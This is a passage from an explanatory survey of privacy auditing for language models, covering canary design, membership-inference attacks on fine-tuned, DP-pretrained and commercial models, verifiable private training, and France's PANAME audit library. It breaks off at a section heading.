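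Their own canaries consist of an opening followed by a short secret, usually one token. The secret may be a rare token, an unlikely pair of tokens, or a new token added to the model's vocabulary. Nothing else in the data contains a new token, so the model can learn to predict it only from a canary. For one model fine-tuned without DP, the attack detected 49.6% of the new-token canaries at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 4.2% of the random canaries.

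Panda and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 with DP-SGD at ε = 4, planting half of 1,000 canaries in the training data. Their auditor saw only the final model's token probabilities and made 100 guesses about which canaries had been planted, using the one-run method of Steinke and colleagues. Even if all 100 guesses had been correct, the lower bound on ε at 95% confidence would have been below 4. Averaged over two datasets and two fine-tuning methods, the bound was 0.97 with new tokens, 0.54 with unlikely pairs and 0.09 with random tokens.

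These bounds depended on long training, in which each canary entered about 100 batches. When Panda and colleagues kept ε at 4 but trained for only ten steps, so that each canary entered about one batch, the lower bound fell to zero. It was also zero when the model had to learn the whole canary, not just the secret. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) uses a similar design for Google's Gemma 2, with tokens already in its vocabulary that never occur in the fine-tuning data.

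### Emails written at high temperature

No real email would contain a newly invented token, so Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, looked for canaries that resemble private data but still stand out. They fine-tuned Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on about 466,000 emails from the energy company Enron that US regulators had made public during an investigation.

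They generated the canaries by asking a version of the same model for a realistic internal email from a large American energy company between 1998 and 2002, using different sampling temperatures T. The model draws each token with probability proportional to p^(1/T), where p is the token's original probability, so a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. At T = 0.8, one canary discusses a late propane delivery. At T = 2, another begins sensibly but becomes incoherent, and at T = 3 the text is mostly fragments in many languages. Since the prompt uses no private data, the auditor can read these emails and plant extra copies without exposing anyone.

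Mitchell and colleagues compared them with five other designs:

- random tokens
- real Enron emails that they had kept out of the training data
- the opening of a real email with an ending written by the model
- an unseen pair, made of two tokens that each occur once in the training data but never together, repeated 30 times
- a template filled in with an invented name, age, address, job and phone number

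The high-temperature emails were the easiest to detect by membership inference, whether the training data held 1, 3, 10 or 30 copies of each. Canaries made of random tokens were hard to detect unless each appeared 30 times. Temperatures between 0.8 and 1.5 worked best when the attack had to reconstruct the last 10 tokens of a canary from the first 50.

The fine-tuning method explains this. Mitchell and colleagues used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The rank of a LoRA model determines how many weights it adds, and so how much it can memorize. In tests on a smaller Gemma model, the most detectable canaries had temperatures of 0.8 to 1 at rank 4, 1.5 at rank 16 and 2 at rank 64. When all the weights were trained, the model memorized even random tokens. Mitchell and colleagues note that this agrees with *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy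 Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026), which also found that LoRA gives more protection to unusual records.

### Scoring a canary

The score of a canary c is

s(c) = log Pr(c | fine-tuned model) − log Pr(c | original model).

The second term corrects for some texts being easier to predict than others. The score compares two models, whereas the likelihood ratio used in Bayes' rule compares how often a given score occurs among planted canaries with how often it occurs in the control group.

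Mitchell and colleagues summarize the difference between the groups with μ, the parameter of Gaussian DP. A mechanism satisfies Gaussian DP with parameter μ if telling two neighbouring datasets apart is at least as hard as telling apart two normal distributions whose means are μ standard deviations apart. They estimate μ from the attack's error rates with the same Gaussian formula that Nasr and colleagues used for single training steps. They try many thresholds and report the largest estimate. With 3,000 canaries in each group and a small correction to avoid infinite results, perfect detection gives a μ estimate of 7.17.

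An attack that detects 75% of the planted canaries at a false positive rate of 25% has μ ≈ 1.35. For the same two rates, the usual formula gives a lower bound on ε of ln 3 ≈ 1.1, while a Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1.35 has ε ≈ 6.2 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The larger figure assumes that the Gaussian shape continues into the tails, where the experiment has little data. Picking the threshold with the largest μ also biases the result upwards, as Dorseuil and colleagues found for other audits, so these values are estimates, not guaranteed lower bounds.

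### Measured and proven leakage under weak noise

Most of these experiments did not use DP. In a separate test, Mitchell and colleagues trained the smaller Gemma model with DP-SGD, using one copy of each canary and a noise multiplier of 1/256. They kept the noise this low to match the quality of a model trained without DP.

| Training steps | Proven μ | μ if a record enters an average number of batches | Canaries with a measured μ above 1.35 |
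|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,350 | 9,300 | 443 | Only those with T from 0.8 to 1.5 |
| About 2,700 | 13,000 | 572 | Only high-temperature emails |

The proven figures assume that a record enters every batch. A μ of 13,000 corresponds to an ε of about 85 million, and even the more realistic μ of 572 corresponds to about 166,000, so neither offers any protection. The test therefore could not have refuted the privacy claim. It does show that an auditor using only one of the older designs, including unseen pairs, would have missed leakage that Mitchell and colleagues consider unsafe. Panda and colleagues' bound of about 1 at a proven ε of 4 is more informative about a guarantee that someone might rely on.

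### What a repeated canary tests

Mitchell and colleagues' main results use ten copies of each canary, so removing a canary removes ten records, while the usual guarantee covers the removal of one. Under pure DP, r copies can multiply the odds by up to e^(rε), and under Gaussian DP the parameter for r copies is at most rμ. The auditor must therefore divide a lower bound obtained from r copies by r before comparing it with the guarantee for one record. If a company claims ε = 1 and an audit with ten copies gives a lower bound of 6, the audit does not contradict the claim, because it shows only that ε is at least 0.6.

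Approximate DP needs a further correction because δ also grows, to

δ · (e^(rε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

The auditor has to calculate the lower bound at this larger δ and then divide it by r. For ten copies, δ increases by a factor of about 13,000 at ε = 1 and about 4 × 10¹⁵ at ε = 4, so at ε = 4 the formula gives no guarantee for any ordinary δ. Dividing μ instead avoids this problem.

Training on one record many times needs no such correction. In Panda and colleagues' audit, each canary was a single record that appeared in about 100 batches, and the proven ε of 4 already covered every training step.

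The uncorrected result can still be the relevant one for a person whose data appears repeatedly. Someone who sends ten nearly identical emails, or puts the same phone number in every signature, has weaker protection than the guarantee for a single email. To protect such people, a company can make the user the privacy unit and clip each user's total contribution. The auditor should then plant a whole artificial user and treat all of that user's emails as one canary.

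### Auditing synthetic text

Some organizations keep the fine-tuned model private and publish only text it generates. Generating text is post-processing, so if the training satisfied DP, the privacy loss stays within the original guarantee however much text is published. Without DP, no such guarantee limits what the text may reveal.

In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral on movie reviews and news articles, with 12 copies of each planted canary. Their most successful attack on the text the model generated counted how often each pair of neighbouring words occurred, then checked whether the canary's pairs were unusually common. Its AUC was between 0.62 and 0.74, compared with 0.91 or more for an attack on the model itself. A canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often to be as detectable from the text as from the model.

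Meeus and colleagues could detect stranger canaries more easily from the model itself, but very strange canaries had almost no effect on the text it generated. A model can memorize gibberish without producing anything like it when asked for a movie review. Canaries with a realistic opening and an unusual ending worked better for detection from generated text, because the model was more likely to generate text that began in a similar way.

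Mitchell and colleagues used a more sensitive attack. They generated 100,000 emails from the fine-tuned model, fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on those emails, and scored the canaries on that copy. Small changes spread across thousands of emails can add up in the copy's weights even if no email resembles a canary. The table shows the results with ten copies of each canary.

| Canary | μ, word-pair attack | μ, second model | Detected by the second model at 1% false positives |
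|---|---|---|---|
| Generated email, T = 2 | 0.16 | 2.50 | 33% |
| Generated email, T = 0.8 | 0.13 | 1.87 | 17% |
| Real opening, generated ending | 0.27 | 2.04 | 17% |
| Real email | 0.23 | 1.45 | 12% |
| Random tokens | 0.20 | 0.61 | 2% |

With groups of this size and a free choice of threshold, chance can easily give a μ of 0.1 to 0.2, so the word-pair attack found almost nothing. The comparison puts the attack at somewhat of a disadvantage, because Meeus and colleagues strengthened their version with additional reference models. With three copies of each canary, the second model's μ was never above 0.70. Dividing by the number of copies reduces the highest value in the table to 0.25 for a single record. Mitchell and colleagues did not vary the amount of generated text, so their results do not show how quickly evidence accumulates as an organization publishes more of it.

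### The same epsilon with different leakage

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Privacy Variance*, asked whether models with the same proven ε reveal similar amounts about their training data. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on Enron emails and Llama 2 models on TOFU, a set of invented author profiles. For each ε from 1 to 16, they tried 15 to 60 combinations of batch size, number of steps and learning rate, adjusting the noise so every combination had the same ε and δ. They kept only the models that achieved at least 90% of the best model's improvement on the task.

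They then measured memorization directly. For Enron, one measure was the length of the shortest prompt that made the model produce a secret such as a phone number. For TOFU, they asked the model which genre an author writes in and checked whether the answer contained the right one. At ε = 8, some Llama 2 models named the right genre for more than 80% of authors, while others had learned very little about them. The spread grew with ε, model size and dataset size.

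Hu and colleagues found that increasing the learning rate, the number of steps or the batch size increased memorization. The learning rate had the largest effect, followed by the number of steps and then the batch size. The learning rate doesn't affect the proven ε, because it only rescales a gradient that already contains the noise, but it does change how far training moves the weights. The usual advice for getting a more accurate model at a fixed ε is to increase all three, which also leads to more memorization. For the same learning rate and total number of examples processed, Hu and colleagues recommend using larger batches and fewer steps.

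All of this is consistent with the guarantee. At ε = 8, the guarantee allows an adversary's confidence about one record to rise from 1% to 97%, so a model can comply whether or not it reveals a secret. Some of the secrets also appear in more than one record. The TOFU dataset in the example contains about four paraphrased versions of each original record, and under the simple group rule, four records have a combined ε of 32.

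The results limit how well ε can rank models by leakage. For a single Laplace count, a smaller ε always means more noise and less leakage. With DP-SGD, a model at ε = 4 could memorize more than a differently trained model at ε = 8. A regulator who tests one model at ε = 8 and finds little memorization therefore cannot assume that every model at ε ≤ 8 is equally safe. Epsilon still limits the worst outcome for each record, but leakage below that limit depends on training choices that a published ε does not reflect.

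Auditing does not yet fill this gap. Hu and colleagues audited their models with Panda and colleagues' method, and the resulting lower bounds had a rank correlation of only −0.13 with memorization of the real secrets. The bounds correlated much more strongly with how well the model had learned its task (0.71 in absolute value). Hu and colleagues could not tell whether the audit was too weak or whether a model's true ε has little to do with this kind of memorization.

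### Identifiers already in the data

Planting canaries requires control over training. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) instead uses random-looking strings that the training data already contains, such as cryptographic hashes and Ethereum addresses. A hash may be a string of 40 characters from 0–9 and a–f, with every combination equally likely. An auditor who finds one in the training data can generate others in the same format, put each into the same surrounding text, and check which version the model assigns the highest probability. Before training, each string was equally likely to be the real one, so the randomness of the hash replaces the auditor's coin flip.

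With c candidates, including the real one, pure DP limits the probability of ranking the real one first to

e^ε / (c − 1 + e^ε).

At ε = 5, the limit is 99.3% for two candidates and 83% for 32. With two candidates, the limits for large values of ε are all close to 100%, so an auditor needs a great many identifiers to tell those values apart. The limits are further apart with 32 candidates. If an auditor correctly identified all 197 strings in an experiment, they could support a lower bound on ε under pure DP of about 4.2 with two candidates per string and about 7.6 with 32.

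Rossi and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning Pythia models, whose training data is publicly known, on 197 identifiers from a collection of computer code. The table shows the average lower bound over four runs of a 1-billion-parameter model.

| Proven ε | 2 candidates | 8 candidates | 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 1.83 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 1.09 | 2.18 |
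| No DP | 0.98 | 2.33 | 3.78 |

Adding candidates tightened the bound considerably, but raising the proven ε from 5 to 100 hardly changed it. The conditions also favoured the auditor, because the identifiers and their surrounding text were the only training data and the model went through them 20 times. Rossi and colleagues tried two ways of ranking the candidates and reported the better result, which can inflate the bound. Their test also uses the replace-one relation, so a bound slightly above a published add/remove ε would not necessarily indicate an error.

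The method requires the auditor to generate the alternatives in exactly the same way as the real strings arose. When Rossi and colleagues deliberately used the wrong mix of upper- and lower-case letters, the alternatives became distinguishable from the real strings even for data that the model had never seen. An identifier that occurs in many documents is also a repeated canary and needs the same correction. Because the auditor can do all this after training, Rossi and colleagues also apply the idea to pretrained models, to test whether a particular dataset was in the training data.

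### Unusual records and ordinary ones

A DP guarantee covers every possible record, so one strange canary that leaks too much is enough to refute it. The common objection that canaries measure the worst case therefore does not matter for testing a DP claim. The objection concerns the risk to other people. Few people write emails in broken fragments of several languages, so detecting such an email may be little evidence of the risk to anyone else.

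The objection is stronger when a company uses canaries to describe the risk to its customers. Hu and colleagues' audit results were barely correlated with the memorization of real phone numbers and author profiles. The correlation stayed low even when they looked only at the most exposed secret in each model, so averaging over many secrets does not fully explain the result. Natural identifiers have a similar limitation because they are common in code and rare in personal writing. Rossi and colleagues found 13,182 of them in the GitHub section of the Pile, a large public training dataset, but only four in its Enron section.

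Auditors who treat unusual canaries as the worst case can also underestimate the risk to ordinary records. In Mitchell and colleagues' audit of synthetic text, μ was 1.45 for real emails but only 0.61 for random-token canaries. Which records are most exposed depends on how much the model can memorize and on what the company releases, so an audit needs several kinds of canary.

To learn about ordinary records, an auditor can leave a random selection of real emails out of training and use them as the control group for the emails that remain. This requires access to private data but no extra copies of anyone's emails. A single ordinary email produces a weak signal, especially under DP, so the audit may give a lower bound near zero even if a better attack could identify some of the senders.

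## Pretrained language models that outsiders can only query

Fine-tuning with DP protects only the fine-tuning data. Most of a language model's training text comes from pretraining on huge web collections, and private fine-tuning does not erase what the model memorized then. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) warn in *VaultGemma* that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security, and they instead trained a model with DP from the start.

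Most commercial models come with no differential privacy guarantee, and outsiders have limited means of testing what these models reveal about their training data. They cannot plant canaries, they rarely know what the training data contained, and they often see only the text that the model generates.

### A model pretrained with differential privacy

Google released VaultGemma in 2025. It has 1 billion parameters and was then the largest openly available language model pretrained entirely with DP. Google trained it on the same data mixture as its earlier Gemma 2 model, 13 trillion tokens of mostly English web pages, code and scientific articles. Training used DP-SGD for 100,000 steps, with an average batch of about 518,000 text sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.61.

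The whole training run satisfies DP with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Apart from the small failure probability, an adversary who starts out 50% confident that a particular sequence was in the training data can reach at most 88% confidence, and one who starts at 1% can reach at most 6.9%. Anyone can download the weights and query the model without limit, but the bound still holds because this is post-processing.

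Although tiny, δ is roughly one divided by the number of sequences in the dataset, since thirteen trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens. A δ of that size does not by itself rule out the full exposure of one sequence, though DP-SGD does not fail in that way.

Sinha and colleagues also tested for memorization by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text and checking whether it produced the next 50, either exactly or with small differences. VaultGemma never did, whereas every Gemma model trained without DP had memorized a detectable share. With no successes, the true rate for text of this kind is probably below about 3 in a million. But the test detects only exact or near copies and has no control group of unseen text, so it gives no lower bound on ε.

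The privacy protection considerably reduced the model's quality. VaultGemma correctly answered 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. The similarly sized Gemma 3 answered 40%, and the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019, answered 6%. Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe, so DP may not explain the whole gap between it and VaultGemma. Sinha and colleagues judged VaultGemma roughly comparable to ordinary models from five years earlier.

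### Facts that appear in many sequences

VaultGemma's privacy unit is one sequence of 1,024 tokens, which need not match a document or a person. Google packed short documents into one sequence and split long ones across several. The same document could also appear up to seven times in the data mixture, and repeated sequences count as separate units under the guarantee.

Suppose someone's home address appears on a web page that the mixture includes seven times. The group rule from the previous section multiplies ε by seven and δ by an even larger factor. The table shows how the guarantee weakens as a fact appears in more sequences. The last column ignores δ.

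| Sequences containing the fact | Combined ε | Combined δ | Highest posterior from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.9% |
| 3 | 6 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 80% |
| 7 | 14 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.99% |
| 13 | 26 | above 1 | no limit |

A privacy guarantee for single sequences gives weaker protection to information that appears in many of them. This is partly intended, because a model should learn a capital city or a prime minister's name from the thousands of pages that mention it. But the protection is also weaker for a private phone number that its owner posted on twenty forums. Making the person the privacy unit would protect the phone number, but this is hard to do with web text because nobody has labelled which people each page is about.

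The memorization test is some evidence that actual leakage is smaller, since its million samples probably included repeated documents. The test would not have detected a model that had learned the address but output it in different words.

### What repeated sampling gains

A chat service usually returns text without the probabilities behind it, but an outsider can estimate them by repeating a request. If someone asks a model 1,000 times for the next word of a sentence and gets "Tuesday" 120 times, the model gives that word a probability of about 12%, with a standard error of one percentage point. More requests make the estimate more precise.

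Repeated queries do not remove the randomness of training, because it is fixed in the weights and affects every reply in the same way. Another training run on the same data would have started from different weights and seen the text in a different order, and DP-SGD would have added different noise at every step. That run might have produced a model that gives "Tuesday" a probability of 10% or 15%.

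Suppose an attacker's score for a text is higher by d, on average, in models trained on that text than in models that were not. Let s be the standard deviation of the score between training runs and τ the standard deviation that comes from sampling a single reply. After M replies, the two hypotheses lie

d / √(s² + τ²/M)

standard deviations apart. With d = 0.5s and τ = 5s, this gap is 0.10 after one reply and 0.45 after a hundred, but it can never exceed 0.5. If the scores are normally distributed, the attack's AUC rises from 0.53 to 0.62 and can never exceed 0.64. For repeated noisy counts, s is zero because the server draws all of its noise afresh, and the gap grows without limit.

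### Estimating the probability of a whole text

Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, built an attack that needs nothing but the model's replies. It tests whether a passage was in the training data as follows:

1. At each word of the passage, the attacker gives the model everything up to that point and asks for the next word, M times.
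2. The attacker compares the replies with the true word. An exact match counts as 1, and a word with a similar meaning counts as a fraction. The average serves as an estimate of the true word's probability.
3. The attacker takes the logarithm of each estimate and averages over the passage. This gives a score L₀.
4. The attacker repeats the process with seven texts from the training data placed before the passage, which gives L_mem, and again with seven texts from outside the training data, which gives L_non.

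The final score is (L_non − L_mem) / L₀, and a high value suggests that the passage was in the training data. The partial credit for similar words makes the estimates more stable when M is small, but because of it, even unlimited sampling would not give the model's exact probability for the passage.

Niu and colleagues tested three commercial models from 2025 with M = 10.

| Model | AUC | Detected at 5% false positives | Cost of the test |
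|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.910 | 67.3% | $267 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.782 | 36.5% | $78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.663 | 22.1% | $241 |

The average detection rate is 42.0%. Each test took about 240,000 requests but covered only 226 short passages, half of them presumed to be in the training data. A 5% false positive rate therefore corresponds to only five or six passages, so the detection rates are imprecise.

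In a separate test on the open model Pythia, the AUC rose from 0.68 with 10 samples per word to 0.81 with 50 and 0.84 with 100. Most of the improvement came before 70 samples. One would expect this pattern when sampling noise shrinks but other differences between texts remain.

### Passages from different decades

The passages came from WikiMIA-25, a test set that Yi and Li (2026) introduced in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*. The supposed members describe events added to Wikipedia in 2015 and 2016, and the non-members describe events added between March and September 2025. Developers have not confirmed that the older passages were in their training data, but they probably were, since most language models train on Wikipedia.

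The dates are a more serious problem. A passage about 2025 mentions people, products and events that are absent from an older model's training data. It would be harder to predict than a passage about 2015 even if the model had trained on neither. An attack could therefore separate the two groups well without detecting membership.

The added texts in step 4 may make this worse. In this test, the seven texts from outside the training data are also about 2025, and the seven presumed members are about 2015 and 2016. Adding seven passages about 2025 should make an eighth easier to predict, whether or not the model trained on any of them. On an older test set, also divided by date, the AUC of the attack on Pythia rose from 0.59 without the added texts to 0.85 with them. When the added texts were code from GitHub, with correct membership labels, the AUC fell to 0.57.

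Niu and colleagues think the added texts amplify a membership signal. An effect of the dates would produce the same pattern, and their experiments do not separate the two explanations. The 42% measures how well the attack distinguishes old Wikipedia passages from new ones, and it is unknown how much of that success comes from membership.

### Reference models

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by training their own models on randomly chosen text. They used the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which experimentally estimates the two probabilities needed for Bayes' rule.

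The attacker collects twice as many texts as the training set needs and trains many reference models, each on a random half. Any given text is then in the training data of about half of these models. The attacker measures each model's loss on the text and fits one normal distribution to the losses of the models that trained on it and another to the rest. If the target model's loss is ℓ, the likelihood ratio is

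N(ℓ; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(ℓ; μ_out, σ_out²),

where N is the normal density with the given mean and variance. The comparison is specific to each text. A nursery rhyme has a low loss in every model, so a low loss in the target model is no evidence that it trained on that copy of the rhyme.

Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with the GPT-2 architecture, without DP, on up to 50 million web texts each. They used 128 reference models per attack because using 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%. The table shows results for models that saw each text once and had about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common choice for making the best use of computing power.

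| Parameters (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

The attack beat random guessing at every size but never reached an AUC of 0.7. One reason is that each text influences the model only once, among millions of others. When Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model with two passes over half of the data, keeping the total amount of training the same, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Texts seen late in training also tended to be more vulnerable to the attack.

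The researchers had expected the AUC to be about the same at every model size, and they do not fully explain why it varies. The results therefore give little basis for predicting the risk for commercial models, which are far larger. An average AUC can also hide a few texts that are easy to detect, so the difficulty of finding a typical record does not show that ordinary pretraining protects every record.

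Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract a text and how easily they could detect its membership in the training data. An extraction test that finds no memorized text, like VaultGemma's, is therefore weak evidence about membership. VaultGemma's protection against membership inference rests on the DP proof.

LiRA is too expensive for most outsiders. Training one reference model with a billion parameters takes about 20 billion tokens, so training 128 takes about 2.6 trillion. To attack a commercial model, an outsider would have to imitate a far more expensive training run 128 times without knowing the architecture, training method or data mixture. Attacks without reference models are cheaper, but they often do little better than guessing when the members and non-members come from the same source.

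### The missing non-members

To show that a model trained on a particular text, an outsider needs to know how often the test flags comparable texts that were not in the training data. LiRA's experiments measure this rate on randomly excluded texts, and audits measure it on unplanted canaries, but outsiders have no such group of texts for a deployed model.

Niu and colleagues report a detection rate of 42% and a false positive rate of 5%, which give a likelihood ratio of 8.4 and would raise a prior of 50% to 89%. But the 5% applies to passages about 2025. If the test also flagged 30% of passages about 2015 that the model had never seen, the likelihood ratio for an old passage would be 1.4, and the posterior only 58%. Measuring the actual false positive rate for old passages requires old passages that the developer left out of the training data at random.

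For the same reason, an auditor cannot put these rates into the usual formula and report that ε is at least ln(0.42/0.05) ≈ 2.1. More queries do not help, because they only measure the same mixture of effects more precisely.

Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, accept the criticism of date-based tests but continue to use them because hardly any others exist for closed models. Their attack gives the model the opening of a text, samples many continuations, and measures how much they overlap with the real ending. They also built a harder test from two versions of the same Wikipedia summaries, one from the end of 2016 and one from 2024 or later. This removes most differences in topic, but the test is still weaker than a random split because editors had reasons for their changes and a newer version may repeat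 sentences from the older one.

Hallinan and colleagues found that newer OpenAI models such as GPT-4o were harder to attack than GPT-3.5, and suggest that privacy protection is improving. Their attack depends on how closely a model's continuations follow the original wording, so a change in how newer models complete a text could also explain the result.

There are better ways to get evidence from a deployed model, but each works only for certain texts. The random identifiers that Rossi and colleagues used can be compared with others that were equally likely to have appeared. A writer can allow the same comparison by adding a random string to a web page before publication and keeping a list of unused strings. Hallinan and colleagues also cite researchers who argue that verbatim reproduction can prove training use with a controlled false positive rate. A model is very unlikely to produce a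 long and unusual passage word for word by chance, but models don't reproduce most of their training texts this way.

### A sceptical view of the risk

Domingo-Ferrer (2025) argues in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* that researchers and European regulators overestimate the risks of these attacks. In his example, Alice wants to know whether her neighbour Neil was in the training data. She knows his age and job, among other things, and finds that the data included a matching record. Unless the data covers the whole population, that record may belong to someone else who shares those traits, so Neil can plausibly deny that it is his. If the data does cover everyone, Neil's membership is obvious and Alice learns nothing from the match.

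Alice could still hope to learn Neil's income, but if several people in the data match what she knows about him and their incomes differ, she cannot tell which income is his. Domingo-Ferrer concludes that a membership attack lets an attacker infer an unknown attribute with certainty only when the data is exhaustive and the attribute is nearly the same for everyone who matches. He also cites a review of attacks on classifiers in which no attack met all four of the review's conditions: the target model does not overfit, the model is competitive, the attack is reliable, and the attack requires reasonable resources.

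LiRA's results support part of this argument. The attack works on language models that saw each text only once, so it does not require overfitting, but it takes a lot of computation and is not very reliable. VaultGemma's low scores also support his concern that DP makes models less accurate.

His standard of certainty is harder to defend. An insurer or employer may act on a probability, and a rise from 1% to 70% can harm Neil even if he can deny that the record is his. He can also plausibly deny it only if Alice knows just a few common facts. If the record is an email that Neil wrote, or a paragraph containing his name and address, it probably matches nobody else.

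Membership in an exhaustive dataset is not always obvious. If a hospital trains a model on all of its cancer patients, Alice may not know whether Neil is one of them, and if she finds out that he is in the data, she learns that he has cancer. Domingo-Ferrer acknowledges that membership reveals a sensitive attribute when everyone in the data shares a disease. His argument that membership is obvious is therefore more convincing for a general web crawl than for a model trained on medical records.

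### Verifying the training process

An outsider who cannot test a model reliably may be able to check how the developer trained it, but VaultGemma does not allow this check. Its users have to trust Google's description of the training run, because the finished weights do not prove how much noise Google added during training.

Google Research announced a system with externally verifiable DP guarantees on 2 October 2026. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe how it trains models for Gboard, the keyboard on Android phones. It relies on trusted execution environments, which are isolated areas of a computer that even its operator is not supposed to be able to read, and which can prove to outsiders what program they are running. Training works as follows:

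1. Google publishes the training program in a public log, along with a policy that names it as the only program allowed to use the data.
2. Each phone checks the log, encrypts its data and uploads it under that policy.
3. A key server, which also runs in a trusted environment, releases the decryption keys only to the program named in the policy.
4. The program trains the model with DP and releases only the noisy results.

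Outside experts can read the program and check that it adds the right amount of noise. Google can keep some processing steps secret, but only steps that handle each user's data separately and cannot weaken the guarantee.

The system also has to prevent a version of the repeated-query attack. Suppose a program trains for 1,000 rounds, releases the model every ten rounds, and crashes in round 206. It may restart from the state it saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one. Otherwise it would run round 200 again and release a second version of that model with fresh noise. By repeatedly causing crashes, an operator could collect many such versions and average out the noise, as the hospital adversary does with repeated counts.

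Having all the data on the server makes the training more private as well as easier to check. In the old system, phones took part when they happened to be charging and connected to Wi-Fi, and one phone could contribute to up to eight of the first 5,000 rounds of an English model. The new system schedules every upload in advance, so each phone contributes to at most three rounds, spaced much further apart.

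In a live test with 3.5 million devices per group, a model trained with ρ = 0.215 under zero-concentrated DP performed as well as the existing model, which had ρ = 0.641. By the first section's conversion, those values correspond to ε ≈ 4.7 and ε ≈ 8.3 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The guarantee covers all the rounds in which one device takes part, so it protects people with repetitive data better than a guarantee for a single sequence would.

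So far, Google has used the system only for models with up to 10 million parameters, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size. Training a large model entirely inside a trusted environment is often impractical, because most of these environments run on ordinary processors and large models need graphics chips. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes that the trusted environment add the noise and update the model, while an untrusted graphics chip calculates the gradients. The trusted environment then recalculates a random selection of the chip's results to catch cheating.

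Verification is also only as reliable as the hardware. In *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026) identified side channels in Google's own platform that an insider could use to get around the DP guarantee. Side channels are indirect traces of a computation, such as its timing, that reveal something about the data. The public log shows which program ran, but the program may still contain unnoticed mistakes.

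### PANAME, a regulator's audit library

Most existing models have neither a DP guarantee nor a verifiable training record, and European regulators still have to decide whether they contain personal data. Under a 2024 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, a developer cannot presume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. To treat the model as outside data protection law, the developer needs a documented analysis, which in most cases includes attempts to extract data.

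The French data protection authority, CNIL, has helped to build a tool for such tests, called PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models). CNIL launched the 18-month project in June 2025 with France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the government's digital regulation experts at PEReN, and a research programme led by the computer science institute Inria (CNIL, 2026). In *PANAME*, CNIL explains that research on these attacks is scattered, that published code often needs a lot of work before a company can use it, and that there is no standard way to write the tests.

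CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI published the first version of PANAME on 7 December 2026 (Lausson, 2026, *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*). The open-source library can run membership inference, attribute inference and reconstruction attacks, either through a model's public interface or with full access to its parameters. About thirty companies tried it before its release, according to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library*. The partners caution that a negative result cannot definitively rule out leakage.

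A PANAME membership test will be able to establish more when a model's developer runs it, because the developer can hold back random records before training to serve as non-members. An outsider has to find non-members elsewhere, and using a standard library does not make texts from 2025 comparable with texts from 2015.

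## Recovering an attribute or a whole record from a trained model

An adversary who already knows that a hospital trained a model on a patient's record may still want to learn the patient's diagnosis, date of birth, or entire record. Bayes' rule works as before, but with one hypothesis for each possible value of the attribute or record. A correct guess is also harder to interpret, because people can often guess such values without seeing the model.

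### Choosing among m candidates

Suppose the adversary has narrowed the target's record down to m equally likely candidates. Under pure DP with the replace-one relation, the posterior of any one candidate has the same limit as for the random identifiers in fine-tuning data:

e^ε / (e^ε + m − 1).

This is the first section's limit for a prior of 1/m.

| Candidates | Blind guess | ε = 2 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
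| 2 | 50% | 88% | 99.97% |
| 10 | 10% | 45% | 99.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 75% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0007% | 0.3% |

The limit passes 50% when ε exceeds ln(m − 1), which is about 6.9 for a thousand candidates. Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates raises this threshold by about 2.3.

*A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) proves that no smaller limit holds for every mechanism, because generalized randomized response reaches this one. The paper also covers candidates with unequal priors, and attacks on many people at once when those people's records are independent.

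The ε needed to protect a secret depends heavily on the attacker's prior probability of guessing it. Swanberg and colleagues measure an attacker's advantage as (posterior − prior)/(1 − prior) and calculate the largest ε that keeps it below 5% at δ = 10⁻⁵. That ε is 17.8 for a random nine-digit number, 2.37 for the most likely name in an Enron email, and 0.25 for the most popular nine-digit password. These values imply priors of about 0.5% for the name and 18% for the password. An auditor who plants only random numbers could therefore conclude that ε = 10 prevents extraction, although at that ε the guarantee hardly limits what an attacker can learn about people with common passwords.

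### Retraining once for each candidate

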